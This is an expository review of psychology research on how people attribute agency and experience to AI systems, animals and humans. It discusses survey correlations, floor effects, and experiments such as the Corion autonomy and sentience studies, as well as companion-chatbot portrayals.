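| People giving the lowest experience rating | Correlation in the ratings |
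|---|---|
| None | 0.60 |
| 43% | 0.53 |
| 80% | 0.39 |
| 95% | 0.24 |

When 43 percent of people choose the lowest rating, the correlation is only slightly reduced, so this floor effect is unlikely to be the main reason that intelligence and experience correlated at only 0.42 for ChatGPT. More people may have chosen the lowest rating for particular feelings, such as resentment, than for consciousness, which would reduce correlations involving those feelings more. Nearly everyone may give a Roomba or a rock the lowest rating, and a correlation across raters would then be almost meaningless.

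This reasoning assumes that people who give the lowest rating hold differing views that the scale can't record. If someone is certain that ChatGPT feels nothing, zero records their view accurately, and there is no hidden correlation to recover. Ratings alone can't distinguish the two situations, though a question about probability might help. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked US adults in May 2024 how likely it was that any AI system already had subjective experience. The median answer was 5 percent, so at least half of them thought there was some chance of it. The mean was 16 percent, pulled up by a minority with much higher estimates.

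A floor can also make some correlations too large, because people who give ChatGPT the lowest rating for joy will usually give it the lowest rating for fear and guilt as well. These people raise the correlations in the same way that chairs and rocks do in a survey of many entities. Suppose that 57 percent of a sample attribute some feeling to a chatbot, and that among them joy and fear correlate at only 0.3 and the average rating for each is one standard deviation above the floor. If the other 43 percent give both the lowest rating, the correlation across everyone is 0.51. Such ratings strengthen the correlations among feelings but not those between feelings and intelligence, so experience looks more like a separate dimension. This may partly explain why experience was the larger of the two components for ChatGPT.

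Averages for whole systems are also hard to interpret. An average experience rating of 12 could mean that almost everyone chose a number near 12, or that four fifths of people chose 1 and the rest averaged 57. In the second case, the average mainly reflects how many people think the system has feelings. Small differences between systems are also unreliable. If ratings of one system have a standard deviation of about 19 points, as they did for ChatGPT, the average of 490 ratings has a standard error of about 0.9. Among 11 of the 14 systems that Ladak and colleagues tested, almost none of the differences in experience ratings were significant, so there was little variation in experience for agency to correlate with.

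Researchers could deal with much of this by analyzing the ratings in two steps. They would first test whether people who give higher agency ratings are more likely to attribute any experience at all, and then whether agency and experience ratings correlate among those who attribute some. If perceived mind is a single general dimension, both relationships should be positive.

### Has the gap narrowed by 2026?

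AI systems have improved a great deal since these surveys, so people might now credit them with more agency, more experience or both. The ChatGPT survey includes one comparison over time that uses the same question, and it shows no increase in people's willingness to see experience in a chatbot. The share of people who gave ChatGPT the lowest possible rating for consciousness rose from 33 percent to 43 percent over the 13 months to the summer of 2024. The later participants also did an advice-taking task, but this probably doesn't explain the increase, because those who did the task before rating ChatGPT gave slightly higher consciousness ratings than those who did it afterward.

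Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, still found the gap. They recruited passers-by at fairs, shops, campus centers and a museum. Participants rated AI in general on a scale from 1 to 7, then chatted for 15 minutes with a companion created in the Replika app and rated that companion.

| | Agency | Experience | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general, before the chat | 4.24 | 2.31 | 1.93 |
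| The Replika companion, after the chat | 3.92 | 2.29 | 1.63 |

Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, the gaps are about 32 and 27 points, compared with 47 for ChatGPT in 2024. This difference doesn't show that the gap has narrowed. Banks and Li asked people whether they agreed with statements, so a 4 means "neither agree nor disagree," not that the AI has half of some capacity. They also asked about different capacities and different systems. Half of their participants had read a description of the companion that said it had no mind, and the other half had read one that said it had a "deep mind and emotion."

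Differences between questionnaires can easily be this large. In the study by Ladak and colleagues, ChatGPT's agency rating was in the middle of the AI systems, below Cicero's 39.42, and its experience rating was no lower than Roomba's 4.86. The gap between ChatGPT's two ratings was therefore less than 35 points, at least 12 points smaller than in the survey by Colombatto and colleagues. Both samples were US adults. One likely reason for the difference is that "intelligence" in the Colombatto survey included knowing and communicating, which ChatGPT does well, while "agency" in the Ladak study consisted of planning and self-control. Another is that participants in the larger study rated ChatGPT alongside cats and chimpanzees, which may have made its abilities seem more modest.

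Researchers would have to repeat the same questions to detect a real change. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) used the four agency and experience questions from Ladak and colleagues in a study of legal fault with 199 US participants. The wording is therefore the same, but the studies differ in other ways. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues' participants first judged two cases in which a generative AI system had contributed to someone's harm. They then rated whichever generative AI systems they used every day, rather than a named system with a standard description.

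## Experiments that change one perceived capacity and measure another

Researchers gathered nearly all the ratings discussed so far without trying to change what anyone believed about an entity. Such ratings can show that people who credit an entity with planning also tend to credit it with pain, but they can't show why. Seeing an entity as a good planner might make people think it can suffer, or believing that it suffers might make them think it plans. People might also base both judgments on something else, such as how closely the entity resembles a human.

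The implied correlation of 0.83 between planning and pain in the 2007 survey comes from comparing frogs with women and robots, which differ in many ways. It doesn't measure how much more pain people would attribute to a frog if they learned that it plans ahead.

Researchers need an experiment to find out whether information about one capacity changes how people perceive another. They randomly divide participants into groups and describe the same entity to each, varying only the information about one capacity. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if their ratings of a different capacity differ by more than chance would allow, the description caused the difference. This effect is called spillover.

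If a single scale determined every rating, information about an entity's agency could raise its perceived agency only by moving it up that scale, which would also raise its perceived experience. Information about experience would likewise raise perceived agency. The two ratings would also change in a fixed ratio. If a move up the scale adds 60 points to perceived agency and 50 to perceived experience, it should do so whichever capacity people learned about.

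Partial spillover could occur because perceived mind has a general dimension with narrower dimensions beside it, or because people believe that the two capacities usually go together. Partial spillover alone therefore doesn't show how people reach their judgments.

### One capacity described, two measured

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with a total of 2,702 US adults. All four were about Corion, a fictional "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems and searches for information.

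In Experiment 1, 254 people read one of two matched sets of facts about Corion. One group read that Corion can turn itself on at any time and acts independently. They also read a short story in which a breeze cooled the room and Corion turned itself on, abandoned its calculations and read about wind and heat. The other group read that Corion can never turn itself on, and that it stayed off after the breeze until someone needed a calculation.

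Experiment 2 used the same design with 256 new participants but varied sentience. One group read that Corion has a wide range of moods and emotions and felt intense pleasure at the breeze. The other read that it has no senses or emotions and felt nothing.

Participants in both experiments then rated Corion from 0 to 100. The perceived autonomy score averaged their ratings on six questions, including whether Corion can control itself and decide its own goals, so it is close to agency. The perceived sentience score averaged their ratings on another six, including whether Corion can feel pain and perceive with its senses, so it is close to experience.

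The table gives each effect in points and as Cohen's d, the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. The spillover effects in points are the midpoints of the published confidence intervals.

| Corion described as | Rise in perceived autonomy | Rise in perceived sentience |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous, compared with not autonomous | 63 points (d = 3.20) | 30 points (d = 1.30) |
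| Sentient, compared with not sentient | 37 points (d = 1.64) | 63 points (d = 2.91) |

Psychologists usually call a d of 0.8 large, so the spillover was large in both directions. The autonomous Corion must have averaged at least 30 out of 100 for sentience, although participants had read nothing about its feelings. ChatGPT averaged only 12 for experience in the survey by Colombatto and colleagues, which used different questions.

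Neither experiment had a group that read only neutral facts about Corion, so the 30-point difference in Experiment 1 could combine a rise caused by the autonomous description with a fall caused by the other one. A large fall is unlikely there, because people already rate AI systems low on feeling. It is more plausible that a fall contributed to the 37-point difference in Experiment 2. People usually credit AI systems with some agency, so reading that Corion can't sense anything may have made it seem less autonomous than an ordinary assistant.

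The results don't fit a strict one-dimensional account. For each point that perceived autonomy rose, perceived sentience rose by about half a point in Experiment 1 but by 1.7 points in Experiment 2. If both ratings reflected a single dimension, the two ratios should be about the same. A curved relationship between the ratings could make the ratios differ somewhat, but the ratings covered similar ranges in the two experiments, and one ratio is more than three times the other.

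Part of the mismatch may arise because someone who has just read that Corion acts independently will probably rate it as highly independent, whatever they think of its mind. Such answers inflate the effect on the capacity described but not the spillover to the other capacity.

The experiments also show how a manipulation can strengthen a correlation. In Experiment 2, perceived autonomy and perceived sentience correlated at 0.78 across all participants. Some of that correlation arose because half of them read a description that raised both scores. Removing the difference between the groups leaves a correlation of about 0.6 among people who read the same description. The experiment can't show why the two ratings still correlate. The correlation could reflect a general impression of Corion's mind or a habit of choosing high or low numbers.

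### When people learn about both capacities

In Experiments 3 and 4, Pauketat and colleagues gave every participant information about both capacities, describing a Corion as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Experiment 3 (741 participants) kept the labels "autonomy" and "sentience" from the earlier experiments, while Experiment 4 (1,451 participants) dropped them.

Spillover became much smaller. The researchers report it as partial eta squared, the share of variance that a manipulation explains after excluding the variance explained by the other manipulations. Autonomy information explained 2 percent of the variance in perceived sentience in both experiments, and sentience information explained 5 percent of the variance in perceived autonomy in the first and 4 percent in the second. On the same measure, spillover in Experiments 1 and 2 would be about 30 and 40 percent.

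The next table converts the results to d. It also compares each spillover effect with the effect of describing the rated capacity directly.

| | One capacity described (Experiments 1 and 2) | Both described, with labels (Experiment 3) | Both described, no labels (Experiment 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of autonomy information on perceived sentience | 1.30 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| As a percentage of the effect of sentience information | 47% | 8% | 10% |
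| Effect of sentience information on perceived autonomy | 1.64 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| As a percentage of the effect of autonomy information | 59% | 13% | 17% |

Participants had no difficulty telling the two capacities apart. The effects in Experiment 3 imply that the Corion with only autonomy scored about 2.9 standard deviations higher on perceived autonomy than the Corion with only sentience, and about 3.1 lower on perceived sentience. A single scale cannot represent that reversal. But the reversal is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because participants had just read which capacity each Corion had.

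The most natural explanation of the smaller spillover is that people infer what they haven't been told. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 40 percent chance that an autonomous assistant has feelings and a 10 percent chance that a non-autonomous one does. If the reader is told only whether the assistant is autonomous, their estimates for the two assistants will differ by 30 percentage points. If the reader is also told whether the assistant has feelings, its autonomy will no longer affect the estimate.

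If people judged sentience from a single overall impression of mind, learning that Corion is autonomous would raise perceived sentience even when they had already read that it feels nothing. Autonomy information did raise perceived sentience, and the researchers found no reliable evidence that the effect depended on whether Corion was described as sentient. But the effect was only a quarter of a standard deviation, so an overall impression could have had only a weak influence. Some participants may also have doubted the statements about Corion's feelings and relied on what they knew about its autonomy instead.

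Inference could also explain why sentience information had more spillover than autonomy information. Pauketat and colleagues point out that a machine that is autonomous but not sentient, such as a Roomba, is easier to imagine than one that is sentient but not autonomous. In their pilot study, 100 people ranked the capacities that make up sentience, and free will was among those they associated with it. Some participants may therefore have taken "sentient" to mean partly autonomous.

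The researchers also ran exploratory factor analyses and found three dimensions, with sentience distinguishable from autonomy. In Experiments 3 and 4, they had varied these two capacities independently, so the ratings were almost bound to have at least two dimensions. The results from those experiments are therefore weak evidence of how people normally see minds.

### Could something else explain the results?

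The descriptions overlapped with the sentience questions. One of the questions was about perceiving with the senses, and a Corion that turns itself on when a breeze cools the room seems to have noticed the breeze. Participants may therefore have given higher sentience ratings because of the story's details, without thinking that autonomous machines tend to have feelings.

The later experiments don't rule out this explanation. In them, participants who read that Corion has no sensing capacities could no longer conclude that it had felt the breeze, so the overlap would have mattered less. Experiment 1 does provide evidence against the explanation. Its six sentience questions had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.95, which implies an average correlation of about 0.76 between them. If the description had changed only the answers to the question about the senses, those answers would have correlated much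 more weakly with the others. Some overlap is still likely, and comparing the two groups on the pain question alone would give a better estimate of how far autonomy affects perceived feeling. The researchers have published the data needed for this comparison.

Participants might also have guessed the aim of the study and tried to help. In Experiments 1 and 2, each person saw only one description, and the recruitment notice called the research a "Social Science Study." Someone who read about autonomy would have struggled to guess that the researchers were also interested in how it affected ratings of pain, although the questions about sentience offered a clue. Guessing is a bigger problem in Experiments 3 and 4, where participants saw the autonomy facts and the sentience facts side by side. This layout presents the two as separate things, so some participants may have kept their ratings separate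 because they thought the researchers wanted that.

The comparison across experiments has its own weakness, because participants were not randomly assigned to read about one capacity or both. The samples differed, and Experiment 3 took place after the release of ChatGPT, when people may have become more used to capable machines without feelings. However, participants in Experiment 3 were no less responsive in general. Autonomy information raised perceived autonomy by 3.31 standard deviations, compared with 3.20 in Experiment 1.

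Researchers could settle most of this with a single experiment. They would describe Corion as autonomous, as not autonomous, or without mentioning autonomy, and do the same for sentience, which gives nine combinations. If people infer capacities that the description doesn't mention, information about autonomy should have a large effect when sentience isn't mentioned and a small effect when it is. The group told about neither capacity would be the neutral group that the four experiments lack.

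### A label that raised agency alone

A weaker manipulation produced no spillover from agency to experience. Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, showed 143 people eight short reports of accidents in which someone was injured. Four reports attributed the injury to an "autonomous robot" and four to a "machine", but the wording was otherwise identical. On seven-point scales, the robot label raised perceived agency by 0.30 points and perceived experience by 0.01.

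In Experiment 1 of the Corion studies, experience rose by half as much as agency. The same ratio here would have raised experience by about 0.15. The confidence interval for the effect on experience was −0.02 to 0.04, so spillover of that size is very unlikely.

Experience ratings may not have changed because they were already at the bottom of the scale. The standard error for experience was 0.01, compared with 0.05 for agency, so people's experience ratings must have hardly differed between the two labels. This would happen if nearly everyone chose the lowest rating for both. Someone who firmly believes that industrial equipment feels nothing won't rate its experience higher just because it seems slightly more in control of itself. The result is good evidence that people can attribute more agency to a machine without attributing more experience, but not that larger changes in agency would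 also leave experience ratings unchanged.

### Chatbots presented as companions

Real descriptions of AI seldom isolate one capacity. In *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested three broader portrayals of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on 470 US adults with little knowledge of AI. Three groups each watched a different video, less than five minutes long, that presented the models as machines that predict the next word, as useful tools, or as companions. A baseline group watched no video.

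Participants then rated language models from 1 to 7 on 40 capacities. The companion video raised the average rating to 3.37, compared with 2.89 at baseline. The machine and tool videos had no reliable effect, with averages of 2.80 and 2.90. Explaining how a chatbot predicts words therefore didn't noticeably reduce the mind people saw in it, perhaps because most already thought of it as a machine.

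The researchers sorted the capacities into the body, heart and mind groups of Weisman and colleagues. The companion video raised ratings in all three groups, by about half a point overall, and the size of the increase did not differ reliably between them. This looks like movement along a single scale, but the groups started at very different levels, with mind capacities rated about three points higher than body capacities, and the video left most of the gaps between them in place.

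The later paper, *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), analyzes the same 470 people but reaches a partly different conclusion. This time the researchers grouped the capacities by a factor analysis of the participants' own ratings and found that the effect depended on the kind of capacity.

| Grouping | Capacities | Comparison | Companion video | Difference |
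|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 paper | Body | 1.63 | 2.00 | 0.37 |
| 2025 paper | Heart | 2.48 | 3.05 | 0.57 |
| 2025 paper | Mind | 4.58 | 5.05 | 0.47 |
| 2026 paper | Physiological | 1.12 | 1.14 | 0.02 |
| 2026 paper | Emotional | 1.62 | 2.15 | 0.53 |
| 2026 paper | Cognitive | 4.47 | 5.00 | 0.53 |

The comparison group is the baseline in the 2025 paper and all the other participants in the 2026 paper, but this difference matters little because the machine and tool videos had no reliable effect. The new grouping of capacities matters more. The body group's 15 capacities included intentions, thoughts and free will as well as hunger and tiredness, so when the video raised the ratings for intentions, it also raised the "body" average, which hid the lack of change in physiological capacities.

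The regrouped results are better evidence about spillover because the participants' own ratings determined the groups. Cognitive and emotional ratings rose by the same amount, which suggests that they share a dimension that excludes bodily needs. A strictly single dimension would have to include hunger too, but hunger may be a special case because most people can be certain that software doesn't eat.

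The video also suggested more than one capacity. It compared talking to a language model to talking to a close friend who truly cares, which implies both intelligence and feeling. Chen and colleagues identified five capacities mentioned in the video, including knowing things and understanding how others feel, and analyzed them separately. Average ratings of these five rose from 4.13 to 5.12, and ratings of the other 35 rose from 2.66 to 3.05. The effect therefore extended to capacities the video didn't mention, but it was weaker for them. These results don't show whether perceived intelligence increased perceived feeling or the reverse, since the video suggested both.

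In August 2025, nine months after the original survey, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and ten of the capacities. The companion video again raised the ratings, and its effect did not differ reliably from the original one. This replication provides little evidence about experience because its five "emotional" capacities were free will, thoughts, intentions, beliefs and self-awareness, none of which is a feeling.

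The same data contain two hints that cognitive and emotional ratings can change separately. Between the two surveys, average cognitive ratings fell from 5.58 to 5.22, while emotional ratings hardly changed (2.14 and 2.19). Everyone in the second survey also answered factual questions, either before or after rating the capacities, with help from a fictitious language model that often gave incorrect or inconsistent responses. Among those who had watched the companion video, people who answered the questions first gave lower cognitive ratings than people who rated the capacities first (5.41 compared with 5.83), but not reliably lower emotional ratings. Seeing a chatbot make mistakes may therefore reduce its perceived intelligence without affecting how much inner life people see in it. However, emotional ratings were already close to the bottom of the scale, so they had less room to fall.

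### Harm can raise or lower perceived mind

Ward, Olsen and Wegner (2013) showed in *The Harm-Made Mind* that people's ratings of a mind can change even when they learn nothing new about its capacities. In four experiments, participants attributed more mind to a patient in a vegetative state, a robot or a corpse after learning that someone had intentionally harmed it. In one story, a nurse deliberately unplugged the patient's food supply. According to an Association for Psychological Science press release, *People Attribute Minds to Robots, Corpses That Are Targets of Harm*, participants credited harmed entities with more self-control and planning as well as feeling.

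We would expect that combination if perceived mind had a general dimension. Harm is obviously connected with pain but not with planning, so an increase in both suggests that participants saw more mind overall. Ward said in the release, "Minds don't create morality, morality creates minds." In *Seeing the mind of robots*, Küster and Swiderska (2020) later tested the idea by showing 253 people pictures of human and robot characters, and also found that harm increased perceived mind.

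The fifth experiment found the opposite effect for a fully conscious victim. Participants read about Sharon, a woman whose boss either did or did not physically abuse her. Live Science's *Don't Hurt That Robot! How Morality Muddles Perception of a Mind* reports that those who read about the abuse thought she was less aware and less able to feel pain. So harm raised perceived mind in entities that seemed to have little and lowered it in a person who clearly had a mind, but the capacities changed together in each case.

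The finding also matters for the Corion experiments. Before rating Corion, every participant read that its boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues stopped. Every group read the same story, so the story couldn't create a difference between groups by itself. But it may have made participants more willing to see feelings in an assistant that already seemed autonomous, which would make the spillover in Experiment 1 larger than it would be without the story.

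### When agency falls and experience rises

The clearest experimental evidence against a single scale comes from ratings of ordinary adults. Many theorists have argued that focusing on a person's body makes others see the person as an object. Gray, Knobe and colleagues (2011), in *More Than a Body*, observed that this idea treats mind as one continuum from none to full, with the person seen as having somewhat less of it. They predicted that a focus on the body would lower perceived agency but raise perceived experience.

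In the first experiment, 159 people saw a photograph of a man or a woman that showed either only the face or the face and upper body. Another experiment, based on ratings from 527 people, used photographs of ten adult film actors, each pictured clothed and naked in the same pose. A smaller experiment used three pictures of the same woman. Participants compared each person's capacities with the average person's on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant equally capable.

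| Change in the picture | Agency | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| From face only to face and upper body | 3.23 to 2.90 | 3.38 to 3.65 |
| From clothed to naked, ten people | 3.26 to 2.92 | 3.18 to 3.28 |
| From clothed to a sexual pose, one woman | 2.92 to 2.58 | 2.91 to 3.45 |

The two ratings moved in opposite directions each time. The researchers also produced this pattern without changing how much of the body was visible. They showed 28 people women's faces only, and had them judge some of the women on attractiveness and others on professionalism. Participants later saw the women they had judged on attractiveness as having relatively less agency and more experience.

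In the largest experiment by Gray, Knobe and colleagues, agency ratings fell by 0.34 points and experience ratings rose by only 0.10, so the naked actors were rated as having less mind overall. A general decrease combined with a shift toward experience would describe those ratings better than the researchers' own term, a redistribution of mind, in which the total stays the same.

The measures were also rough. In the first experiment, the three experience questions had a Cronbach's alpha of only 0.21, so the researchers dropped hunger and kept pleasure and desire, which correlated at 0.23. An increase in "experience" may therefore come mainly from one or two capacities. A person posing undressed might seem more interested in pleasure without seeming more sensitive to pain. And since everyone knows that adults can plan and feel, answers about how one adult compares with the average partly describe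 personality. The experiments show that agency and experience can move in opposite directions within the narrow range of ordinary adults, but not that they would do so for a frog or a robot.

FORRT's *More than a body*, an entry in a database of replication studies, records only one replication attempt, from 2021, in which Feldman and Ivard reported replicating all the findings. Other studies of objectification agree that a focus on the body lowers perceived agency, but have found that it lowers perceived experience as well. Gray, Knobe and colleagues acknowledge several of these studies and suggest that hostility toward the person in the picture may explain the difference. *Seeing Eye to Body*, a review of objectification research, concludes that focusing on women's physical features leads others to perceive them as objects lacking mind, which is much closer to the single-scale account.

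Physical appearance can also raise both kinds of rating. In the experiment with ten actors, participants attributed more agency (r = 0.23) and more experience (r = 0.20) to people they found more attractive. The researchers suggest a halo effect, in which attractive people seem better in other ways too. In the smaller experiment with one woman, though, perceived attractiveness correlated with agency (r = 0.36) but barely with experience (r = 0.04).

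## Explanations of why the ratings rise and fall together

The halo effect of attractiveness is one possible reason why ratings of agency and experience rise and fall together, but it can hardly explain why people credit a dolphin with more of both than a clam. Four broader explanations make different predictions:

- People have learned that thinking and feeling go together, because the animals and people they know seem to have a lot of both or little of either. The two ratings should then come apart for any entity that people know to be an exception.
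- People judge how similar an entity is to a human and base every rating on that. Among entities that seem equally similar to humans, ratings of thinking and feeling should then be almost unrelated.
- People first decide whether a thing is alive, and give it low ratings on everything if it isn't. The correlation should then mostly vanish in a list of living things, and a tree should get higher ratings than a chatbot.
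- Raters have habits, such as choosing high numbers or letting one impression color every answer. The same people should then also give high ratings for qualities that have nothing to do with mind.

### Similarity to humans

In 1993, Eddy, Gallup and Povinelli asked American students how similar they were to various animals and how capable the animals were of higher-order thinking, especially of understanding other minds. Primates, dogs and cats ranked next after humans, in that order, according to *Does social distance modulate adults' egocentric biases when reasoning about false beliefs?* (Farrar and Ostojić, 2018). The students still considered these animals much less similar to themselves than other people were.

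Evolutionary closeness to humans doesn't explain why dogs and cats rank high, since mice are more closely related to humans than either. *Anthropomorphism in Human–Animal Interactions*, a review of research on how people see animals, quotes an early study that attributed such ratings to perceived similarity and to people's "affectionate bond" with some species. A rating of similarity may therefore partly measure fondness. Because the 1993 study's questions were about thinking, it can't show whether similarity explains the link between thinking and feeling.

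A newer study, *Animal Images Database* (Possidónio, Graça and colleagues, 2019), had 509 Portuguese adults rate photographs of 120 animals on seven-point scales. Each person rated 12 randomly chosen animals on 11 qualities, including similarity to humans, capacity to think and capacity to feel. The table gives the averages for five of the 12 classes of animal.

| Class | Similarity to humans | Thinking | Feeling | Negative (1) to positive (7) |
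|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammals | 3.72 | 5.26 | 5.83 | 5.27 |
| Birds | 2.56 | 4.37 | 5.26 | 4.73 |
| Fish | 2.15 | 3.46 | 4.41 | 4.49 |
| Arachnids, such as spiders | 1.76 | 3.10 | 3.89 | 2.65 |
| Bivalves, such as clams | 1.43 | 2.17 | 2.85 | 4.23 |

Across the 12 classes, the averages for thinking and feeling correlate at 0.99. Similarity correlates with thinking at 0.95 and with feeling at 0.92, and the three rankings of the classes are almost identical. Similarity could therefore account for nearly all of the agreement between thinking and feeling, but so could anything else that increases from clams to mammals, such as brain size or how much the animals move.

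The differences between raters are harder to explain by similarity. People who gave animals higher average ratings for thinking also gave them higher ratings for feeling (r = 0.66), while similarity correlated with thinking at 0.48 and with feeling at only 0.28. From these three figures, we can estimate how strongly thinking and feeling would correlate among people who see animals as equally similar to humans:

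(0.66 − 0.48 × 0.28) / √((1 − 0.48²)(1 − 0.28²)) = 0.62.

Holding perceived similarity constant barely lowers the correlation. The true drop may be somewhat larger, because a single question measures similarity imprecisely and most animals were rated near the bottom of the scale.

Similarity may not raise ratings of every capacity equally. In the Portuguese ratings, similarity was more closely tied to thinking than to feeling. But Callahan and colleagues cite an earlier study by Bastian and colleagues in which seeing an animal as similar to humans led people to attribute sensations such as pain to it more than intellect.

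People judge animals' similarity to humans differently for thoughts and for feelings. Neldner, Maurits and colleagues (2026), in *Children and adults across 15 countries believe in human uniqueness of mind*, interviewed 1,025 children and adolescents and 190 adults. They asked whether animals have thoughts and feelings and, if so, whether these are like those of humans. Participants generally said that animals have both. In every society, they denied that animals think as humans do, but opinions on whether animals feel as humans do varied more between cultures. Someone who considers a dog's feelings human-like but its thoughts quite different cannot be basing both ratings on a single judgment of how similar the dog is to humans.

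Bodily resemblance to humans may matter even less when people already see a lot of feeling in animals. *Experience with animals, religion, and social integration predict anthropomorphism across five countries* reports that participants gave monkeys an average emotion score of 0.87 and other animals 0.86, apparently out of a maximum of 1. The difference was statistically significant but tiny, even though participants considered monkeys physically similar to humans. However, both scores were so close to the maximum that monkeys had little room to score higher than other animals.

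### What people know about particular animals

What people know about an animal's behavior can outweigh its appearance when they rate its mind. In *Evaluation of Animal "Intelligence" by University Students* (Nakajima, 1992), 117 students rated the intelligence of 60 kinds of animals on a 100-point scale. The ratings generally rose from the amoeba to the chimpanzee, but dogs and dolphins scored as high as primates. Birds that mimic sounds scored higher than other birds, and social insects scored higher than other insects. The Japanese monkey scored higher than the orangutan and the gorilla, which are closer relatives of humans. A honey bee's body is no more human than a beetle's, so the students were presumably thinking of what bees do.

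If learned association explains the correlation with feeling, however, an animal that seems clever should also seem to feel more. This doesn't always seem to happen. In the survey by Callahan and colleagues, invertebrates such as the octopus ranked higher on cognitive traits than on emotive ones. But the emotive traits included guilt and shame, and people might have credited a clever octopus with pain more readily than with guilt or shame.

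Experts show a similar pattern to the general public. *Animal emotions and consciousness*, a survey of animal behavior researchers, found that they were more likely to attribute emotions and consciousness to species closer to humans. Yet 81 percent of them said that evolutionary closeness was "not at all necessary" for an animal to have emotions. Similarity may have influenced them even though they don't endorse it as a criterion, or the evidence they know may be strongest for mammals. Large majorities also attributed emotions to most cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses. Cephalopods are very distant relatives of humans, so knowledge of their behavior is a more likely reason than similarity.

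The learned association explanation also has a difficulty that more data on animals can't remove, because people can't observe animals' feelings directly. They can watch a chimpanzee solve a problem, but they have to infer its pain from a wince or a scream, using what they know about human pain. *On seeing human* (2007) builds a theory of anthropomorphism on this idea. It proposes that people apply their knowledge of humans to other agents when that knowledge comes readily to mind and seems to fit, and that they do so more when they want to explain an agent's behavior or want company. On this account, what people learn about animals' feelings already depends on a comparison with humans.

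People can judge an animal's similarity to humans by its behavior as well as its body. Urquiza-Haas and Kotrschal (2015) conclude from earlier studies that people project more mental states onto animals that resemble humans in either respect. If a dog's whimper counts as similar to human behavior, the explanations based on learned association and similarity overlap, and ratings of familiar mammals can't separate them.

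The two explanations still predict different ratings for capacities at which humans are not the best. Someone who relied only on overall similarity would rate humans above dogs even for the sense of smell, while someone who used specific knowledge would not. The survey of 21 entities by Weisman and colleagues included one such capacity, "doing computations," and it was the only one of 40 that hardly loaded on the general factor. People evidently use specific knowledge when they have it, and overall similarity may matter more when they don't.

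### Alive, but with little mind

Being alive is not enough to earn an entity high ratings. On the single scale constructed by Tzelios and colleagues, viruses, bacteria and trees ranked close to Siri and Google. A university, a court of law and the International Red Cross all ranked above the tree, although none of them is an organism. (They do consist of people, so some raters may have had the members in mind.)

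*Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time* (Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre, 2019) offers the best comparison of living things. Raters each saw 22 pairs of photographs, drawn from 52 species that included plants and fungi. One group chose the organism in each pair whose feelings or emotions they felt better able to understand. A species' empathy score was the probability that raters would choose it over a randomly selected alternative.

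The scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.91. Species scored lower the longer ago their ancestors separated from those of humans, up to about 600 million years, beyond which scores stayed at a minimum. Plants and fungi were at this minimum, but so were some animals with unfamiliar body plans, such as bivalves and echinoderms, the group that includes starfish. The researchers suggest that people find it hard to connect with organisms that have no visible head or front end.

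The gradual decline in scores fits similarity better than the other explanations. If people mainly distinguished the living from the nonliving, scores should have differed little between species, and if they mainly distinguished animals from other organisms, a clam should have scored well above a plant. The question was about understanding feelings, so the study doesn't show whether perceived thinking would decline in the same way. Raters also had to choose one organism from every pair, even if they thought neither had feelings.

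Aliveness cannot be the whole explanation, because thinking and feeling correlated at 0.99 in the Portuguese ratings, across classes made up entirely of living animals. Aliveness could still strengthen the correlation in lists that include chairs and rocks, by putting the lifeless items at the bottom of every scale.

A narrower and more plausible version is that people may treat a living body as necessary for feeling but not for thinking. That would explain why God, corporations and AI systems are the entities rated much higher on agency than on experience. It would also fit the experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which a video presenting language models as companions raised their cognitive and emotional ratings but not their ratings for physiological capacities such as hunger. However, this version explains why ratings depart from a single scale. If raters require a living body only for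 experience, nonliving entities can differ in agency while all staying low on experience, which produces a second dimension.

### Habits of the raters

The simplest habit is a preference for high or low numbers. We can write each rating as a sum:

rating = shared view of this entity's capacity + this person's habit + everything else.

When the same people rate every entity, their individual habits of rating high or low average out to a single shift, which is the same for the rock, the dog and the adult human. Adding the same amount to every entity's rating doesn't change a correlation. Some people also use the whole scale while others stay near the middle. After averaging, this stretches or shrinks the shared pattern of ratings by a single factor, which doesn't affect the correlation either. These habits therefore can't have produced the large first component found by Tzelios and colleagues,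 whose students all rated every entity.

If different people rate different entities, their rating habits still affect the averages, because one entity may happen to get more generous raters than another. The effect is small when there are many raters. In the survey by Callahan and colleagues, each species had about 65. If people's habits had a standard deviation of 2 points on the 11-point scale, they would give the species averages a standard deviation of only 2/√65, or about 0.25 points.

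The 2007 survey was even better protected, because most visitors judged only one capacity. Visitors also compared entities in pairs, so they couldn't rate every entity highly.

A halo effect is harder to remove by averaging. If most people like dogs and dislike spiders, and if liking an entity raises every rating of it, the effect will remain in the average of a thousand people's ratings. Spacing out the questions about each entity, as two of the 2022 studies did, wouldn't remove it either.

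The Portuguese study tests this more directly because participants also rated how negative or positive each animal is. They rated arachnids the least positive, well below bivalves, yet credited them with more thinking and feeling than bivalves. Across the 12 classes, holding positivity constant lowers the correlation between thinking and feeling only from 0.99 to 0.98, so liking can't explain why the averages agree. Liking matters more for differences between individuals, where the same adjustment lowers the correlation from 0.66 to 0.56.

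The study also asked people to rate how dangerous animals are, which has little to do with mind. People who rated animals as more dangerous did not rate them higher on thinking (r = 0.01) or feeling (r = −0.06). A strong general preference for high numbers would have made both correlations clearly positive, unless a real tendency to deny mind to dangerous animals happened to cancel it out. Such a preference therefore probably explains little of the 0.66 correlation in this sample.

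### A general tendency to see minds

People may also differ in how readily they believe that nonhuman things have minds, apart from any differences in how they use a rating scale. *Who Sees Human?* (Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley, 2010) introduces the Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire to measure this tendency, and treats it as a stable trait.

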